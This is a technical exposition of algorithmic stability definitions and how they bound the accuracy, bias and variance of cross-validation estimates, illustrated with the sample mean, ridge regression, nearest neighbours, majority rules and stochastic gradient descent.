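Hypothesis stability, also called L1 stability, is E∣Δ⁻∣, the average absolute change in the loss on a new observation. With two classes and 0–1 loss, it is the probability that the prediction for a new observation changes. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Cross-Validation via Loss Stability* (Kumar, Lokshtanov and colleagues, 2013) traces a version of it to Rogers and Wagner (1978) and Devroye and Wagner (1979), who used it implicitly in work on leave-one-out cross-validation for nearest-neighbour and similar local rules.

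Uniform stability is the largest ∣Δ∣ that any single swap can cause, over all training sets and all new observations. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced it in the early 2000s and used it to analyse penalised regression.

Error stability is E∣R(D) − R(D⁻ⁱ)∣, the average absolute change in the fitted model's risk when observation i is removed from the training data. Kearns and Ron (1997) introduced the idea in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation* to help guarantee that the leave-one-out estimate is not much worse than the training error. Their version bounds the change with high probability instead of on average.

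Hypothesis stability and error stability can also be defined by swapping an observation instead of removing one. When all three notions use the same kind of change, uniform stability implies hypothesis stability, because an average change cannot exceed the largest one. Hypothesis stability in turn implies error stability, because increases in loss on some observations cancel decreases on others, so the change in the average loss cannot exceed the average size of the changes. Similarly, a bound on the L_q norm for one q gives a bound for every smaller q. Uniform stability does not always imply hypothesis stability when the two use different kinds of change, because in Lei's even/odd example every swap has a small effect and every removal a large one.

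The cancellation is total for the parity learner when labels are coin tosses. Its risk is 1/2 whatever it predicts, so its error stability is exactly zero, the best possible value. But removing or swapping one training label reverses all its predictions half the time, so its hypothesis stability is 1/2 at every sample size.

### Mean-square stability and loss stability

Mean-square stability is S_ms = E[Δ²], the expected squared change in the loss on a new observation when one training observation is replaced. Kale, Kumar and Vassilvitskii introduced it in 2011. Nachum and colleagues report an error in that paper's main theorem, but the definition does not depend on the theorem.

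S_ms is the square of replace-one stability in the L₂ norm, so a learner with uniform stability b has S_ms of at most b². If all losses lie between 0 and B, then Δ² is at most B∣Δ∣, so a small mean absolute change guarantees a small S_ms. For 0–1 loss, S_ms equals the mean absolute change, since Δ can only be −1, 0 or 1. With unbounded losses, rare but enormous changes can make S_ms infinite even when the mean absolute change is small.

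Kumar and colleagues then weakened the definition. Loss stability first subtracts from each loss the fitted model's own risk:

S_loss = E[(Δ − Δ_R)²], where Δ_R = R(D) − R(Dⁱ)

It is the expected squared change in how much worse or better than average the model does on a new observation. For any two training sets, Δ varies from one new observation to the next, and its mean is Δ_R. A mean square is a variance plus a squared mean, so

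S_ms = S_loss + E[Δ_R²]

This identity implies that S_loss is never larger than S_ms. The two can differ because S_loss is the variance of the change in loss across new observations, so a swap that raises the loss on every new observation by the same amount adds nothing to S_loss.

An invented variant of the parity learner is an extreme case. Every outcome in the population is 1, half the patients are women, and the learner predicts 1 for everyone if its training set contains an even number of women and 0 otherwise. Each fitted model is therefore right about everyone or wrong about everyone. A swap changes the prediction half the time, so S_ms is 1/2, but all new observations have the same loss, so S_loss is 0. Cross-validation measures this learner's fold-model risk exactly, since each model's held-out losses all equal its risk, but it estimates the expected risk, 1/2, very badly. Loss stability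 is therefore suited to the fold-model risk, where a shift in a model's risk moves the estimate and the target together.

Loss stability and error stability do not imply each other. This variant has zero loss stability and an error stability of 1/2, while the original parity learner with coin-toss labels has zero error stability and a loss stability of 1/2. Kumar and colleagues used a learner like the latter to prove that perfect error stability does not guarantee a useful gain from averaging over more folds.

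The terminology differs between papers. Nachum and colleagues use "loss stability" for error stability, the quantity that Kumar and colleagues subtract. Nachum and colleagues use "squared loss stability" for a different quantity, the mean squared gap between the fold-model risk and the deployed-model risk.

The table lists the definitions and the order of magnitude of each for two learners worked out below. A smaller value means a more stable learner.

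| Notion | Formula | Penalised regression, fixed penalty | 1-nearest neighbour, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, L_q | (E∣Δ⁻∣^q)^(1/q) | 1/t | t^(−1/q) |
| Replace-one, L_q | (E∣Δ∣^q)^(1/q) | 1/t | t^(−1/q) |
| Hypothesis (L1) | E∣Δ⁻∣ | 1/t | 1/t |
| Error | E∣R(D) − R(D⁻ⁱ)∣ | 1/t or smaller | 1/t |
| Uniform | largest possible ∣Δ∣ | 1/t | 1 |
| Mean-square, S_ms | E[Δ²] | 1/t² | 1/t |
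| Loss, S_loss | E[(Δ − Δ_R)²] | 1/t² | 1/t |

Some theorems about the expected risk, including the one by Austern and Zhou, also require a second-order condition on how much Δ changes when a second training observation is replaced. This change shows whether one observation's effect on the model depends on the others.

### The sample mean

We return to the learner that predicts the average f of its t training values, with squared-error loss, and assume the population has mean zero and variance σ². The loss on a value z is z² − 2zf + f². Swapping one training value changes f by δ, the new value minus the old one, divided by t, so E[δ²] = 2σ²/t².

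The change in loss has two parts. The change in −2zf depends on the new observation and averages to zero over all of them. The change in f² is the same for every new observation, so it is a shift in risk. Loss stability keeps only the first part:

S_loss = 4σ² × 2σ²/t² = 8σ⁴/t²

With t = 90 and σ² = 1, as in ten-fold cross-validation on 100 observations, S_loss is 0.00099. A swap typically changes a loss by about 0.03, while the losses have a standard deviation of 1.43. For normal outcomes, the shift in risk makes S_ms larger than S_loss by 8/t³ − 4/t⁴, or about 1%.

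With heavy tails, S_ms can be infinite while S_loss is finite. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* gives the example of a population with a finite variance but no finite fourth moment. S_ms is infinite because the square of an extreme training value enters the risk through f². S_loss is still 8σ⁴/t², because it depends on the population only through the variance.

The average also easily satisfies the second-order condition. Replacing two values changes f by the sum of their separate effects, so only the f² term contributes an interaction, whose expected square is 16σ⁴/t⁴.

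### Penalised regression

Ridge regression and related methods minimise the average training loss plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty makes them uniformly stable at rate 1/t.

Let F_D(f) be the average over D of an objective φ(f; z_i) that includes the penalty. Suppose φ differs between any two coefficient vectors by at most C times the distance between them. Suppose also that φ is strongly convex with constant λ, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola λ‖f‖²/2. Moving a distance d from the minimiser of F_D then raises F_D by at least λd²/2.

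Let f be the minimiser for D, f′ the minimiser for Dⁱ, and d the distance between them. Then F_D is higher at f′ than at f by at least λd²/2, and F_Dⁱ is higher at f than at f′ by at least the same amount. Add the two inequalities. The t − 1 observations that the training sets share cancel, and only the swapped pair remains, with weight 1/t. Its contribution is at most 2Cd/t, so

λd² ≤ 2Cd/t, and therefore d ≤ 2C/(λt)

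If the loss also changes by at most C per unit of distance, each loss changes by at most 2C²/(λt). Uniform stability is then of order 1/t, and S_ms and S_loss are at most of order 1/t².

Squared error has no maximum slope C unless the data are bounded, so Lei's version for ridge regression assumes that the observations and the coefficients are bounded. The bound on how far a swap can move the estimate can also be very loose. For a ridge estimate of a mean with outcomes between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the general argument gives a bound of 40/t, but the exact maximum is 1.8/t. The bound is loose because the argument uses only the guaranteed curvature λ, which here comes from the penalty, and ignores the much larger curvature of the squared error.

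The rate requires the penalty λ to stay fixed as data accumulate. If λ shrinks like 1/√t, the bound on uniform stability is only of order 1/√t, and if λ shrinks like 1/t, the bound does not shrink at all.

### Nearest neighbours and the cost of 0–1 loss

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the majority class among the k training observations closest to the new one. It is not uniformly stable. At every sample size, swapping one training observation can reverse the prediction for some new observation, so the largest possible change is 1.

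On average the method is much more stable, since a training observation affects predictions only for new observations near it. For k = 1, replacing one training observation changes the nearest neighbour of z only if that observation or its replacement is the closest to z of all t + 1 observations. By symmetry this has probability 2/(t + 1), or 2.2% with t = 90, and the prediction changes only if the old and new neighbours also have different labels. For larger k, more observations have a vote, but one vote rarely decides the result. A given observation is among the k neighbours with probability k/t, and the other votes are close to a tie with probability of order 1/√k at most. Multiplying these gives the √k/t rate that Kumar and colleagues attribute to Devroye and Wagner.

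The training error of 1-nearest neighbour is zero because each training observation is its own nearest neighbour. But if 80% of labels are 1 regardless of the features, the classifier's risk is 0.32. Stability concerns losses on new observations, so a learner can overfit its training data and still be stable. Cornec points out that the training error can be arbitrarily misleading for a stable learner, which is a reason to cross-validate.

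But 1-nearest neighbour is only moderately stable. In the same example S_ms is 0.64/(t + 1), and S_loss is nearly equal to it, because one swap can shift the overall risk only by an amount of order 1/t. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* describes 1-nearest neighbour as suitably stable for its central limit theorem, but the theorem's main condition is that S_loss be of smaller order than 1/n, and 0.64/t is not. The description may hold when labels contain little noise, but it seems to overstate the method's stability when labels are noisy.

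The 0–1 loss itself contributes to the instability. Consider a classifier that predicts 1 whenever a measurement exceeds the training average. Swapping one training observation moves the cutoff by an amount of order 1/t, and the prediction changes only for new observations that fall between the old and new cutoffs. These make up a share of order 1/t, and the loss on each changes by 1, so S_ms is also of order 1/t. For standard normal measurements it is about 0.45/t. Under a smooth loss, the same shift in the cutoff would change every loss slightly, and S_ms would be of order 1/t².

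### Stochastic gradient descent

Large models are usually fitted by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the coefficients a short step in the direction that reduces the loss on one observation or a small batch. Lei proves a stability bound for a single pass through the data when the objective is strongly convex with constant λ, its slope is at most C, and the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance. The step size at step s is s^(−a)/M, for some a between 0 and 1.

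Two runs that differ only in observation i are identical until step i, which separates them by at most 2C times the step size. Every later step uses the same observation in both runs and, under these assumptions, brings them closer together. The final gap is at most a constant times t^(−a), because many later steps shrink a gap that opens early, and the step size is already small when a gap opens late.

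For losses with bounded slope, S_ms is therefore at most of order t^(−2a), which is smaller than 1/t only if a exceeds 1/2. The theorem also requires the sample to be large relative to M/λ. With a = 0.6 and λ = M/10, this means at least about 200,000 observations.

Lei also proves a result for a linear model whose number of features grows with the data. In this model, the objective for a single observation is not strongly convex, but the average objective is still curved. The proof assumes that the prediction errors are bounded, which Lei considers its most unnatural assumption.

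*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* cites Hardt and co-authors (2016) for uniform stability of order 1/n on convex and non-convex objectives. In the convex case, their bound is proportional to the sum of the step sizes divided by n, so it is of order 1/n only if that sum stays bounded as n grows. If the size of step s is proportional to s^(−a), the sum grows like n^(1−a) and the bound is of order n^(−a), as in Lei's result. For non-convex objectives, the bound also grows with the number of steps.

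### Learners that jump

A learner is unstable when a small change in the data can switch it to a quite different model. The simplest example is the majority rule, which predicts the most common training label for everyone. With coin-toss labels and t = 90, a swap changes the prediction only if the other 89 labels are within one vote of a tie and the new label differs from the old. The prediction changes with probability 0.042, and every loss then changes by 1. S_loss and S_ms are therefore both 0.042, about forty times the value for the sample mean. They shrink only like 1/√t, as Nachum and colleagues note for S_loss, so a hundred times more data makes the rule only ten times more stable. If 60% of labels are 1, ties become very rare, and at t = 900 a swap changes the prediction with probability below one in a billion.

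Stability therefore depends on both the learner and the population. The same procedure can be very stable on one problem and much less stable on another where it must choose between two nearly equal options.

*Variable selection* has the same structure. A learner that predicts the training average if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and predicts zero otherwise, is a one-coefficient version of dropping insignificant variables. If the true mean is exactly at the threshold, a swap carries the average across it with probability of about 0.45/√t, and the prediction then jumps by 1.96/√t, so S_loss is of order t^(−3/2). At t = 90 it is roughly 0.0086, nearly nine times that of the plain average. If the threshold stays fixed instead of shrinking with the standard error, the jump does not shrink either, and S_loss is of order 1/√t, as for the majority rule. The lasso avoids the jump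 in this one-coefficient case because it shrinks the estimate continuously to zero, so a swap never moves its prediction further than it moves the average.

*Deep unpruned trees* are harder to classify. A decision tree divides the data on one feature at a time, and an unpruned one continues until each leaf contains a single class. With one feature and cuts halfway between neighbouring values, it predicts the class of the nearest training value, so it is equivalent to 1-nearest neighbour, with S_ms of order 1/t. With many features it can be less stable. If two features are equally good candidates for the first cut, the choice between them depends on a narrow margin in the sample, as in a tied vote, and a swap can reverse it with probability of order 1/√t. Everything below the first cut may then change. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* includes decision trees among the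 methods its assumptions cover, whereas Kumar and colleagues thought a calculation for trees like the one for the sample mean would be daunting and suggested measuring their loss stability empirically. Kumar and colleagues' caution seems right for trees of unlimited depth.

*Weakly regularised models* can lose stability even when they are linear. For least squares with 20 Gaussian features, the earlier formula for expected risk shows that removing one of 90 observations raises the risk by 0.004, while removing one of 25 raises it by 1.67, from 6 to 7.67. The leave-one-out stability, measured in any L_q norm, is at least as large as this difference, so the same method is stable with 90 observations and very unstable with 25.

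The available guarantees establish little about the stability of neural networks. Lei calls convexity unrealistic for deep networks and suggests assuming it only near the solution that training reaches. That assumption does not rule out training reaching a different solution when one observation is swapped. A typical penalty is also too weak to help. With λ = 0.0001 and 50,000 training images, λt is 5, and the bound for penalised regression would allow a loss to change by 0.4C² even if the objective were convex.

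Models with more parameters than observations can often fit the training data exactly in infinitely many ways, and their stability then depends on which solution the algorithm finds. *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability* (2020) studies kernel machines, which are linear models in a very large set of derived features. As its title indicates, the exact fit with the smallest coefficients is the most stable. Models with little or no explicit penalty may therefore still be stable, but this result is limited to kernel machines and does not establish a rate for deep networks.

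## How stability bounds the error of the cross-validated estimate

If a learner is stable, its cross-validation estimate must be close to the risk it targets, even if nothing else is known about the learner. The results below concern the estimate itself, not its standard error. The simplest applies to leave-one-out cross-validation and the deployed-model risk.

### The leave-one-out bound

Suppose no loss is negative or exceeds B, and removing one training observation changes the loss on a new observation by at most ε on average. Write D for the full sample, so that R(D) is the deployed-model risk. Then

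E[(CV − R(D))²] ≤ B²/n + 6Bε

Lei gives a short proof of this result, which goes back to a 2002 paper by Bousquet and Elisseeff. It starts by expanding the square into E[R(D)²] − 2E[R(D) × CV] + E[CV²]. Each of these terms is an average of products of two losses. Let z and z′ be new observations and x_i and x_j two members of the sample, and define

- P = E[ℓ(z; D) × ℓ(z′; D)], which equals E[R(D)²]
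- Q = E[ℓ(z; D) × ℓ(x_i; D⁻ⁱ)], which equals E[R(D) × CV]
- W = E[ℓ(x_i; D⁻ⁱ) × ℓ(x_j; D⁻ʲ)], the average product of two different held-out losses

E[CV²] also contains the n squared losses, each with weight 1/n², which together add at most B²/n. The mean squared gap is therefore at most B²/n + (P − Q) + (W − Q).

Because all the observations are independent draws from one population, exchanging their names leaves an expectation unchanged. In P, we can therefore use x_i as the test observation instead of z′ and put a fresh draw in its place in the training set. P then becomes E[ℓ(z; Dⁱ) × ℓ(x_i; Dⁱ)], which has the same two test observations as Q but different training sets. For z, the model trains on Dⁱ in P and on D in Q, and this replacement changes the loss by at most 2ε on average. For x_i, it trains on Dⁱ in P and on D⁻ⁱ in Q, and this removal changes the loss by at most ε. Each change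 is multiplied by the other loss, which is at most B, so P and Q differ by at most 3Bε. Exchanging z and x_j in the same way shows that W and Q also differ by at most 3Bε, which gives 6Bε in total.

The theorem also holds for losses with no upper limit if B is the root mean square of the loss and ε is the root mean square of its change. This version covers the training average with normal outcomes of variance 1, for which B is about 1.75 and ε about 2/n. The majority rule with coin-toss labels has B = 1 and ε close to 0.4/√n. The table compares the square root of the bound with the exact root-mean-square gap.

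| Learner | n | Bound on the gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training average | 100 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Training average | 10,000 | 0.049 | 0.014 |
| Majority rule, coin-toss labels | 100 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Majority rule, coin-toss labels | 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.045 |

The bound is more than three times the estimate's actual error in every row, but it shrinks at the same rate as that error for both learners. A hundred times more data makes the estimate ten times more accurate for the training average but only about three times more accurate for the majority rule, because the majority rule is less stable.

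The large errors in the majority rule's cross-validated estimate come from ties. If exactly 50 of 100 labels are 1, removing any observation leaves its own label in the minority, so every held-out prediction is wrong and the estimate is 1, while the true risk is always 1/2. Such ties occur in 8% of samples.

### High-probability bounds and their width

McDiarmid's inequality can limit the probability of a large error more tightly than a bound on the mean squared gap does. If replacing any one of n independent observations changes a function of them by at most c, the probability that the function differs from its mean by u or more is at most 2 exp(−2u²/(nc²)).

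For leave-one-out cross-validation, replacing observation i changes its own held-out loss by at most B. It also changes the training set of the other n − 1 models, and under uniform stability ε each of their losses changes by at most ε. Since every loss has weight 1/n, c is at most B/n + ε, and

P(∣CV − expected risk at size n − 1∣ ≥ u) ≤ 2 exp(−2u² / (n(B/n + ε)²))

The exponential bound allows a typical error of order √n × (B/n + ε), or B/√n + ε√n, which shrinks only if ε is of smaller order than 1/√n. Each of the n observations can move the estimate by ε through the models it helps to train, and n independent movements of that size add up to about ε√n. The mean-square bound shrinks whenever ε goes to zero. With ε = n^(−0.4), for instance, the mean-square bound shrinks while the exponential one grows like n^0.1.

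Even when the inequality applies, it gives wide intervals because it allows for every observation having its largest possible effect. For the training average with outcomes between 0 and 1, B = 1, a replacement changes any other loss by at most 2/(n − 1), and c is 3/n. The 95% interval extends 4.07/√n on either side of the estimate, which is 0.41 for n = 100. The variance of such outcomes is at most 0.25, so this interval excludes almost nothing. If the outcomes are uniform, an interval from the normal approximation extends only 0.015 on either side, 28 times narrower.

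In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Bayle and colleagues found a larger difference in a ridge regression experiment that compared intervals from a published concentration inequality with intervals from central limit theorems. With standardised features, the narrowest concentration interval was 91 times wider than the widest central limit theorem interval. Without standardisation, it was 5 × 10¹⁴ times wider. A concentration interval also requires an upper bound on the learner's stability, and either a bound on the loss or comparable limits on the data. These inequalities are therefore useful for proving that an estimate converges, but much less useful as error bars.

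Cornec derived exponential bounds under weaker conditions, in which stability may fail on a small share of samples. Suppose removing a share p of the data changes the risk by at most an amount proportional to λp, where a larger λ means a less stable learner. The error from training on less data then grows with λp, while the evaluation noise in his general bound is of order 1/√(np), as it would be with a single test fold. Balancing the two gives a test share proportional to (λ²n)^(−1/3), so eight times as much data should halve the test share. His error bound is then of order (λ/n)^(1/3). Under a stronger stability condition, the error is of order λ/√n, and he recommends leave-one-out for large n.

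High-probability bounds can also help an analyst choose between models. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) bounds each candidate's test error by its K-fold error plus a correction. The correction grows with the average change in loss when a fold is left out of training, and with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Among candidates with equal K-fold error, the most stable one has the lowest bound.

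### Sanity-check bounds

Kearns and Ron introduced error stability, which restricts only the fitted model's overall risk. They wanted a modest guarantee, which they called a sanity check, that the worst-case error of the leave-one-out estimate is not much worse than that of the training error.

Error stability alone does not guarantee that the leave-one-out estimate has a small error. The parity learner has perfect error stability when labels are coin tosses, but its leave-one-out estimate is always off by 1/2. The result therefore adds a condition on the learner. A learner that picks the model with the fewest training errors from a fixed class meets this condition if the class has a finite VC dimension d, a measure of how many different labellings its models can produce. For such a class, the training error is within about √(d/n) of the risk for any population.

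The extra condition matters because it keeps the leave-one-out estimate from falling below the training error. Let f be the model fitted to all the data and g the model fitted without observation i. On all n observations, f makes no more errors than g, and on the n − 1 observations other than i, g makes no more errors than f. So f is right about observation i whenever g is. Summing over i shows that there are at least as many held-out errors as training errors in every sample.

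The mean of the leave-one-out estimate is the expected risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. Error stability implies that this is close to the expected risk with n examples, which is close to the expected training error. The leave-one-out estimate therefore exceeds the training error by only a small amount on average. Because it is never below the training error, the gap is rarely large.

Ties in the majority rule are an example of these rare cases. When n is even, the rule's leave-one-out estimate equals the training error in every sample without a tie. At n = 100, the root-mean-square error is 0.05 for the training error and 0.15 for the leave-one-out estimate, and the entire difference comes from the 8% of samples with a tie. A sanity-check bound can therefore hold even when the leave-one-out estimate has a much larger mean squared error than the training error it is meant to improve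 on.

Kearns and Ron also stated that accurate leave-one-out estimation requires error stability. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026) disprove this with a counterexample in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*. The features are uniform on [0, 1] and the label is 1 when the feature exceeds 1/2. When the learner trains on part of the sample, it predicts 0 for everything. When it trains on the whole sample, it returns a classifier whose risk equals the share of 1s in that sample. The held-out errors are the observations labelled 1, so the estimate always equals the deployed-model risk. But with n = 2, removing one observation changes the risk by 1/4 on average. Kearns and Ron overlooked in their proof that increases and decreases in risk can cancel.

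### The cost of training on fewer observations

K-fold cross-validation removes m observations at once, and stability bounds the cost if the analyst imagines removing them one at a time. Each removal changes the expected risk by at most the leave-one-out stability at that sample size, so the whole bias is at most about m × ε. If the stability at size s is C/s, the steps add up to at most

C × log(K/(K − 1))

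This is 0.69C for two folds, 0.22C for five and 0.11C for ten. These values don't shrink as n grows, because each fold holds out a fixed share of the data when K is fixed. For leave-one-out, it is about C/n.

The bound covers the worst case, in which every removal raises the risk by as much as stability allows. In the training-average example with n = 100 and K = 10, the bound on the bias is 0.21, while the true bias is 0.0011. Removing one value shifts the prediction by order 1/n, but the resulting changes in loss mostly cancel across new observations, so the expected risk changes only by order 1/n².

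Some learners lack this cancellation. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2022), in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, construct a regression with one coefficient and a penalty that falls as the sample grows, so that each new observation lowers the loss by up to 2/n. The learner is uniformly stable at rate 2/n, and its losses are at most M. For every n up to e^M, the average absolute error of the K-fold estimate is between 2 log(K/(K − 1)) × (1 − 1/M) and 2 log(K/(K − 1)). With M = 10 and five folds, this error is between 0.40 and 0.45 at every sample size up to about 22,000. They also prove a similar lower bound for stochastic gradient descent.

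Aghbalou and colleagues conclude that no single error bound that vanishes with n can hold for all learners with stability of order 1/n. To construct an example in which the estimate stays wrong for all n, they must let both the largest loss and n times the stability grow like log n. The estimate usually does better for one particular learner and population. If the expected risk converges to a limit as the sample grows, the bias vanishes for every fixed K, because the training size t grows with n. Their result therefore mainly limits what stability alone can guarantee.

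The bias can also change abruptly with the number of training observations. Nachum and colleagues (2025) study a learner that must recover an exact linear rule in d unknowns, with arithmetic modulo a prime q. With d = 85, q = 101 and 100 observations, the deployed model almost certainly finds the rule and makes no errors. Five-fold cross-validation trains on only 80 observations, too few to determine 85 unknowns, so the fold models pick arbitrarily among the rules that fit, and the estimated error is close to 99%. Leave-one-out trains on 99 observations and estimates the error correctly.

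*The corrected estimate.* Aghbalou and colleagues recommend a correction that Burman proposed in 1989:

corrected CV = CV + (error of the full model on all n observations) − (average error of the K fold models on all n observations)

The last two terms estimate how much the risk falls when the training size rises from t to n. In the four-number example from the beginning, the full model has an average squared error of 3.25 on the sample, and each fold model has 5.5. The correction lowers the estimate from 10 to 7.75, while the deployed model's risk is 4.25. Over repeated samples, the uncorrected estimate averages 6, and the corrected estimate averages exactly 5, which is the expected risk at training size n.

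If the learner has uniform stability C/n and losses of at most L, then with probability 1 − 6δ the corrected estimate is within

6C/n + 3(4C + 2L) × √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

of the deployed-model risk. This goes to zero for every fixed K, so the correction removes the part of the error that the lower bound shows to be unavoidable for ordinary K-fold. The constants are large, however. With C = 2, L = 1 and n = 10,000, the 95% bound is still 0.46.

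Aghbalou and colleagues tested the correction by using it to choose the penalty of support vector machines for classification and regression. They compared 1,000 penalty values on each of eight data sets, using three, four and five folds. In all 24 comparisons, the corrected estimate selected a model with a lower test loss than the uncorrected one did. For predicting the strength of concrete, the squared error fell from 147 to 126 with three folds and from 137 to 124 with five. In seven of the twelve classification comparisons, the improvement was 0.006 or less, several times smaller than the reported standard deviations. The experiment measured the quality of the chosen models, so it gives only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the risk estimate.

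When a model learns slowly, even a small bias can invalidate a confidence interval, because the standard error can shrink faster than the bias. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, work out when this happens. Suppose the fitted predictions approach their limit at rate n^(−γ), where γ is 1/2 for parametric models such as linear regression and smaller for more flexible methods. A smooth loss is almost flat near the best prediction, so the extra risk relative to the limit is of order n^(−2γ). With a fixed number of folds, the fold models' extra risk exceeds the deployed model's by a constant fraction, so the bias is also of order n^(−2γ). The standard error is of order n^(−1/2).

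The bias is therefore negligible if γ exceeds 1/4. If γ is 1/4 or below, K-fold intervals for the deployed-model risk have less than the stated coverage in the limit, while leave-one-out intervals remain valid because their bias is of smaller order than 1/n. The theorem assumes smooth losses and leave-one-out stability of smaller order than 1/√n. For nearest-neighbour regression with four features, the worst-case γ is below 1/4 whatever the number of neighbours, so only leave-one-out intervals are always valid.

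The shortfall in coverage appears at smaller sample sizes when the extra risk is larger. Suppose γ = 1/5, the extra risk is c × n^(−0.4) and the losses have standard deviation s. The bias of five-fold cross-validation is then 9% of the extra risk. If c = s, a 95% interval still has 94% coverage at n = 10,000 and 93% at n = 1,000,000. If c = 5s, coverage is 78% at n = 10,000 and 54% at n = 1,000,000. Iyengar and colleagues simulated a random forest in which each tree used only about n^0.4 observations, and found clearly worse coverage for two and five folds than for leave-one-out at large sample sizes.

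They also conclude that K-fold cross-validation never improves on the training error in the order of its bias or in asymptotic coverage. However, the order of the bias leaves out constants. In the earlier least-squares example with 20 features and 100 observations, both biases are of order 1/n, but the training error is too low by 0.45 and ten-fold cross-validation is too high by only 0.04. The result also requires the model to converge, which excludes 1-nearest neighbour with noisy labels, where the training error is zero at every sample size.

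### How much K folds reduce the variance

More folds bring the training size closer to n, but analysts also hope that averaging over folds will reduce noise. To see how much, let G_j be the average loss in fold j minus the risk of the model tested on it. This is the error of an ordinary hold-out estimate with m test cases. Write V for its variance. The difference between the cross-validation estimate and the fold-model risk is the average of the K values G_j, so its variance is

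V/K + (1 − 1/K) × Cov(G_1, G_2)

The mean square of an average cannot exceed the average of the mean squares, so this is never larger than V. Blum, Kalai and Langford proved a guarantee of this kind in 1999 for a classifier that picks one of the K fold models at random for each prediction. Nachum and colleagues point out that such results compare cross-validation with a hold-out set but don't measure how large the advantage is.

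If the covariance were zero, averaging over K folds would divide the hold-out variance by K. Kumar and colleagues showed that the covariance is at most S_loss, so loss stability limits how far the variance of cross-validation can exceed this. The proof uses a swapping argument like the one for leave-one-out.

Let x_i be in fold 1 and x_j in fold 2, and define the centred loss of each as its held-out loss minus the risk of the model that produced it. The covariance is the average product of the two centred losses. Suppose we replace x_j with a fresh draw in the training set of the model that tests x_i. In the new product, x_j appears only as a test observation, and its centred loss averages to zero, so the new product also averages to zero. The covariance therefore depends on the centred loss of x_i only through the change this swap causes. By the same argument, replacing x_i in the other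 training set shows that the covariance depends on the centred loss of x_j only through its change. The covariance is thus the average product of two changes, each with mean square S_loss, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most S_loss.

Cross-validation reduces the hold-out variance V by a factor of nearly K when S_loss is much smaller than V/K, which is normally of order 1/n. In the training-average example with n = 100 and K = 10, V is 0.2044 and S_loss is 0.00099. The variance of the cross-validated estimate is then at most 0.0213, which is smaller than V by a factor of at least 9.6. The exact factor is 9.8.

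Kale, Kumar and Vassilvitskii tried to prove a similar result in 2011 using mean-square stability. According to Nachum and colleagues, the 2011 proof assumes that G_1 averages to zero over the data in fold 2 when the data in fold 1 stay fixed. This assumption is false in general, because if fold 1 contains hard cases, its average loss will exceed the model's risk whatever fold 2 contains. The swapping argument avoids this assumption and, since S_loss never exceeds S_ms, also yields a variance bound in terms of mean-square stability.

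Kumar and colleagues describe their relationship between stability and variance as near-optimal, but Nachum and colleagues show that it can be very loose for a particular learner. They derive an exact formula for the majority rule with coin-toss labels. Every model has risk 1/2 here, so the fold-model, expected and deployed-model risks are equal and only the variance matters. The table applies the formulas to n = 100. Its last column gives the number of fresh test cases that would estimate the risk equally well.

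| Folds | Variance of one held-out fold | Bound from loss stability | Actual variance | Equivalent fresh test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0.031 | 0.0041 | 61 |
| 5 | 0.0125 | 0.038 | 0.0049 | 51 |
| 10 | 0.0250 | 0.040 | 0.0061 | 41 |
| 100 | 0.2500 | 0.042 | 0.0224 | 11 |

With up to ten folds, the bound is larger than the variance of a single held-out fold. With two folds, it exceeds the actual variance by a factor that grows like √n. Bounds based on hypothesis stability are worse. Removing half the data reverses the majority far more often than removing one observation, so these bounds imply that two folds are the least accurate choice. The actual variance with K folds grows like √K/n, so two folds are the most accurate choice and leave-one-out is the least accurate.

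The result extends beyond this simple rule to any learner that minimises its training errors and can choose between at least two models. For each such learner, Nachum and colleagues construct a population in which every observation has the same features and the label is a coin toss between two models' predictions, so minimising training errors means following the majority. On this population, the mean squared error of the cross-validated estimate is at least of order √K/n. Even with the best choice, K = 2, it is about 1.64 times the mean squared error from a fresh validation set of size n.

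This worst case has limited practical relevance. When 60% of labels are 1, the majority rule is so stable that its variance is of order 1/n for any K. The worst-case population also has the same risk at every training size, so it doesn't show the main disadvantage of using few folds, which decided the outcome in the linear-rule example. Nachum and colleagues (2025) split the mean squared error against the deployed-model risk into parts that capture both effects. When the risk varies little between samples, the main parts are the squared difference between fold-model and deployed-model risk, the covariance between folds, and evaluation noise of order 1/n. The linear rule needs many folds because the difference in risk dominates its error.

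The same paper constructs a learner for which extra folds help very little. The learner counts the 1s among its training labels, divides by √m, rounds down, and predicts 0 if the result is even and 1 if it is odd. With coin-toss labels, the covariance between folds is about 0.042/m, however much training data the models share. A single held-out fold has variance 0.25/m, so cross-validation can reduce the variance by a factor of at most about six, however many folds are used.

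## What the naive variance leaves out when the learner is stable

Loss stability keeps the cross-validation estimate close to the fold-model risk. It gives much less control over the gap between the estimate and the expected risk, because that gap also depends on how much the fitted models' risks vary. When the target is the expected risk, the naive variance estimate from individual losses has a bias of −[(m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ]/(n − 1), where ω is the within-fold covariance and γ is the between-fold covariance. Its accuracy therefore depends on how small stability makes these covariances.

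### How far stability limits the covariances

The within-fold covariance ω is the variance of a fitted model's risk. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009), this variance depends strongly on the learner's stability.

The Efron–Stein inequality turns this dependence into a bound. The variance of a random quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. The inequality extends this to a function of several independent inputs. Its variance is at most half the sum, over the inputs, of the average squared change when a fresh draw replaces that input. A model's risk R(D) is a function of t independent training observations, and replacing one of them changes it by Δ_R, so

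ω ≤ (t/2) × E[Δ_R²] ≤ (t/2) × S_ms

The last step holds because E[Δ_R²] equals S_ms − S_loss.

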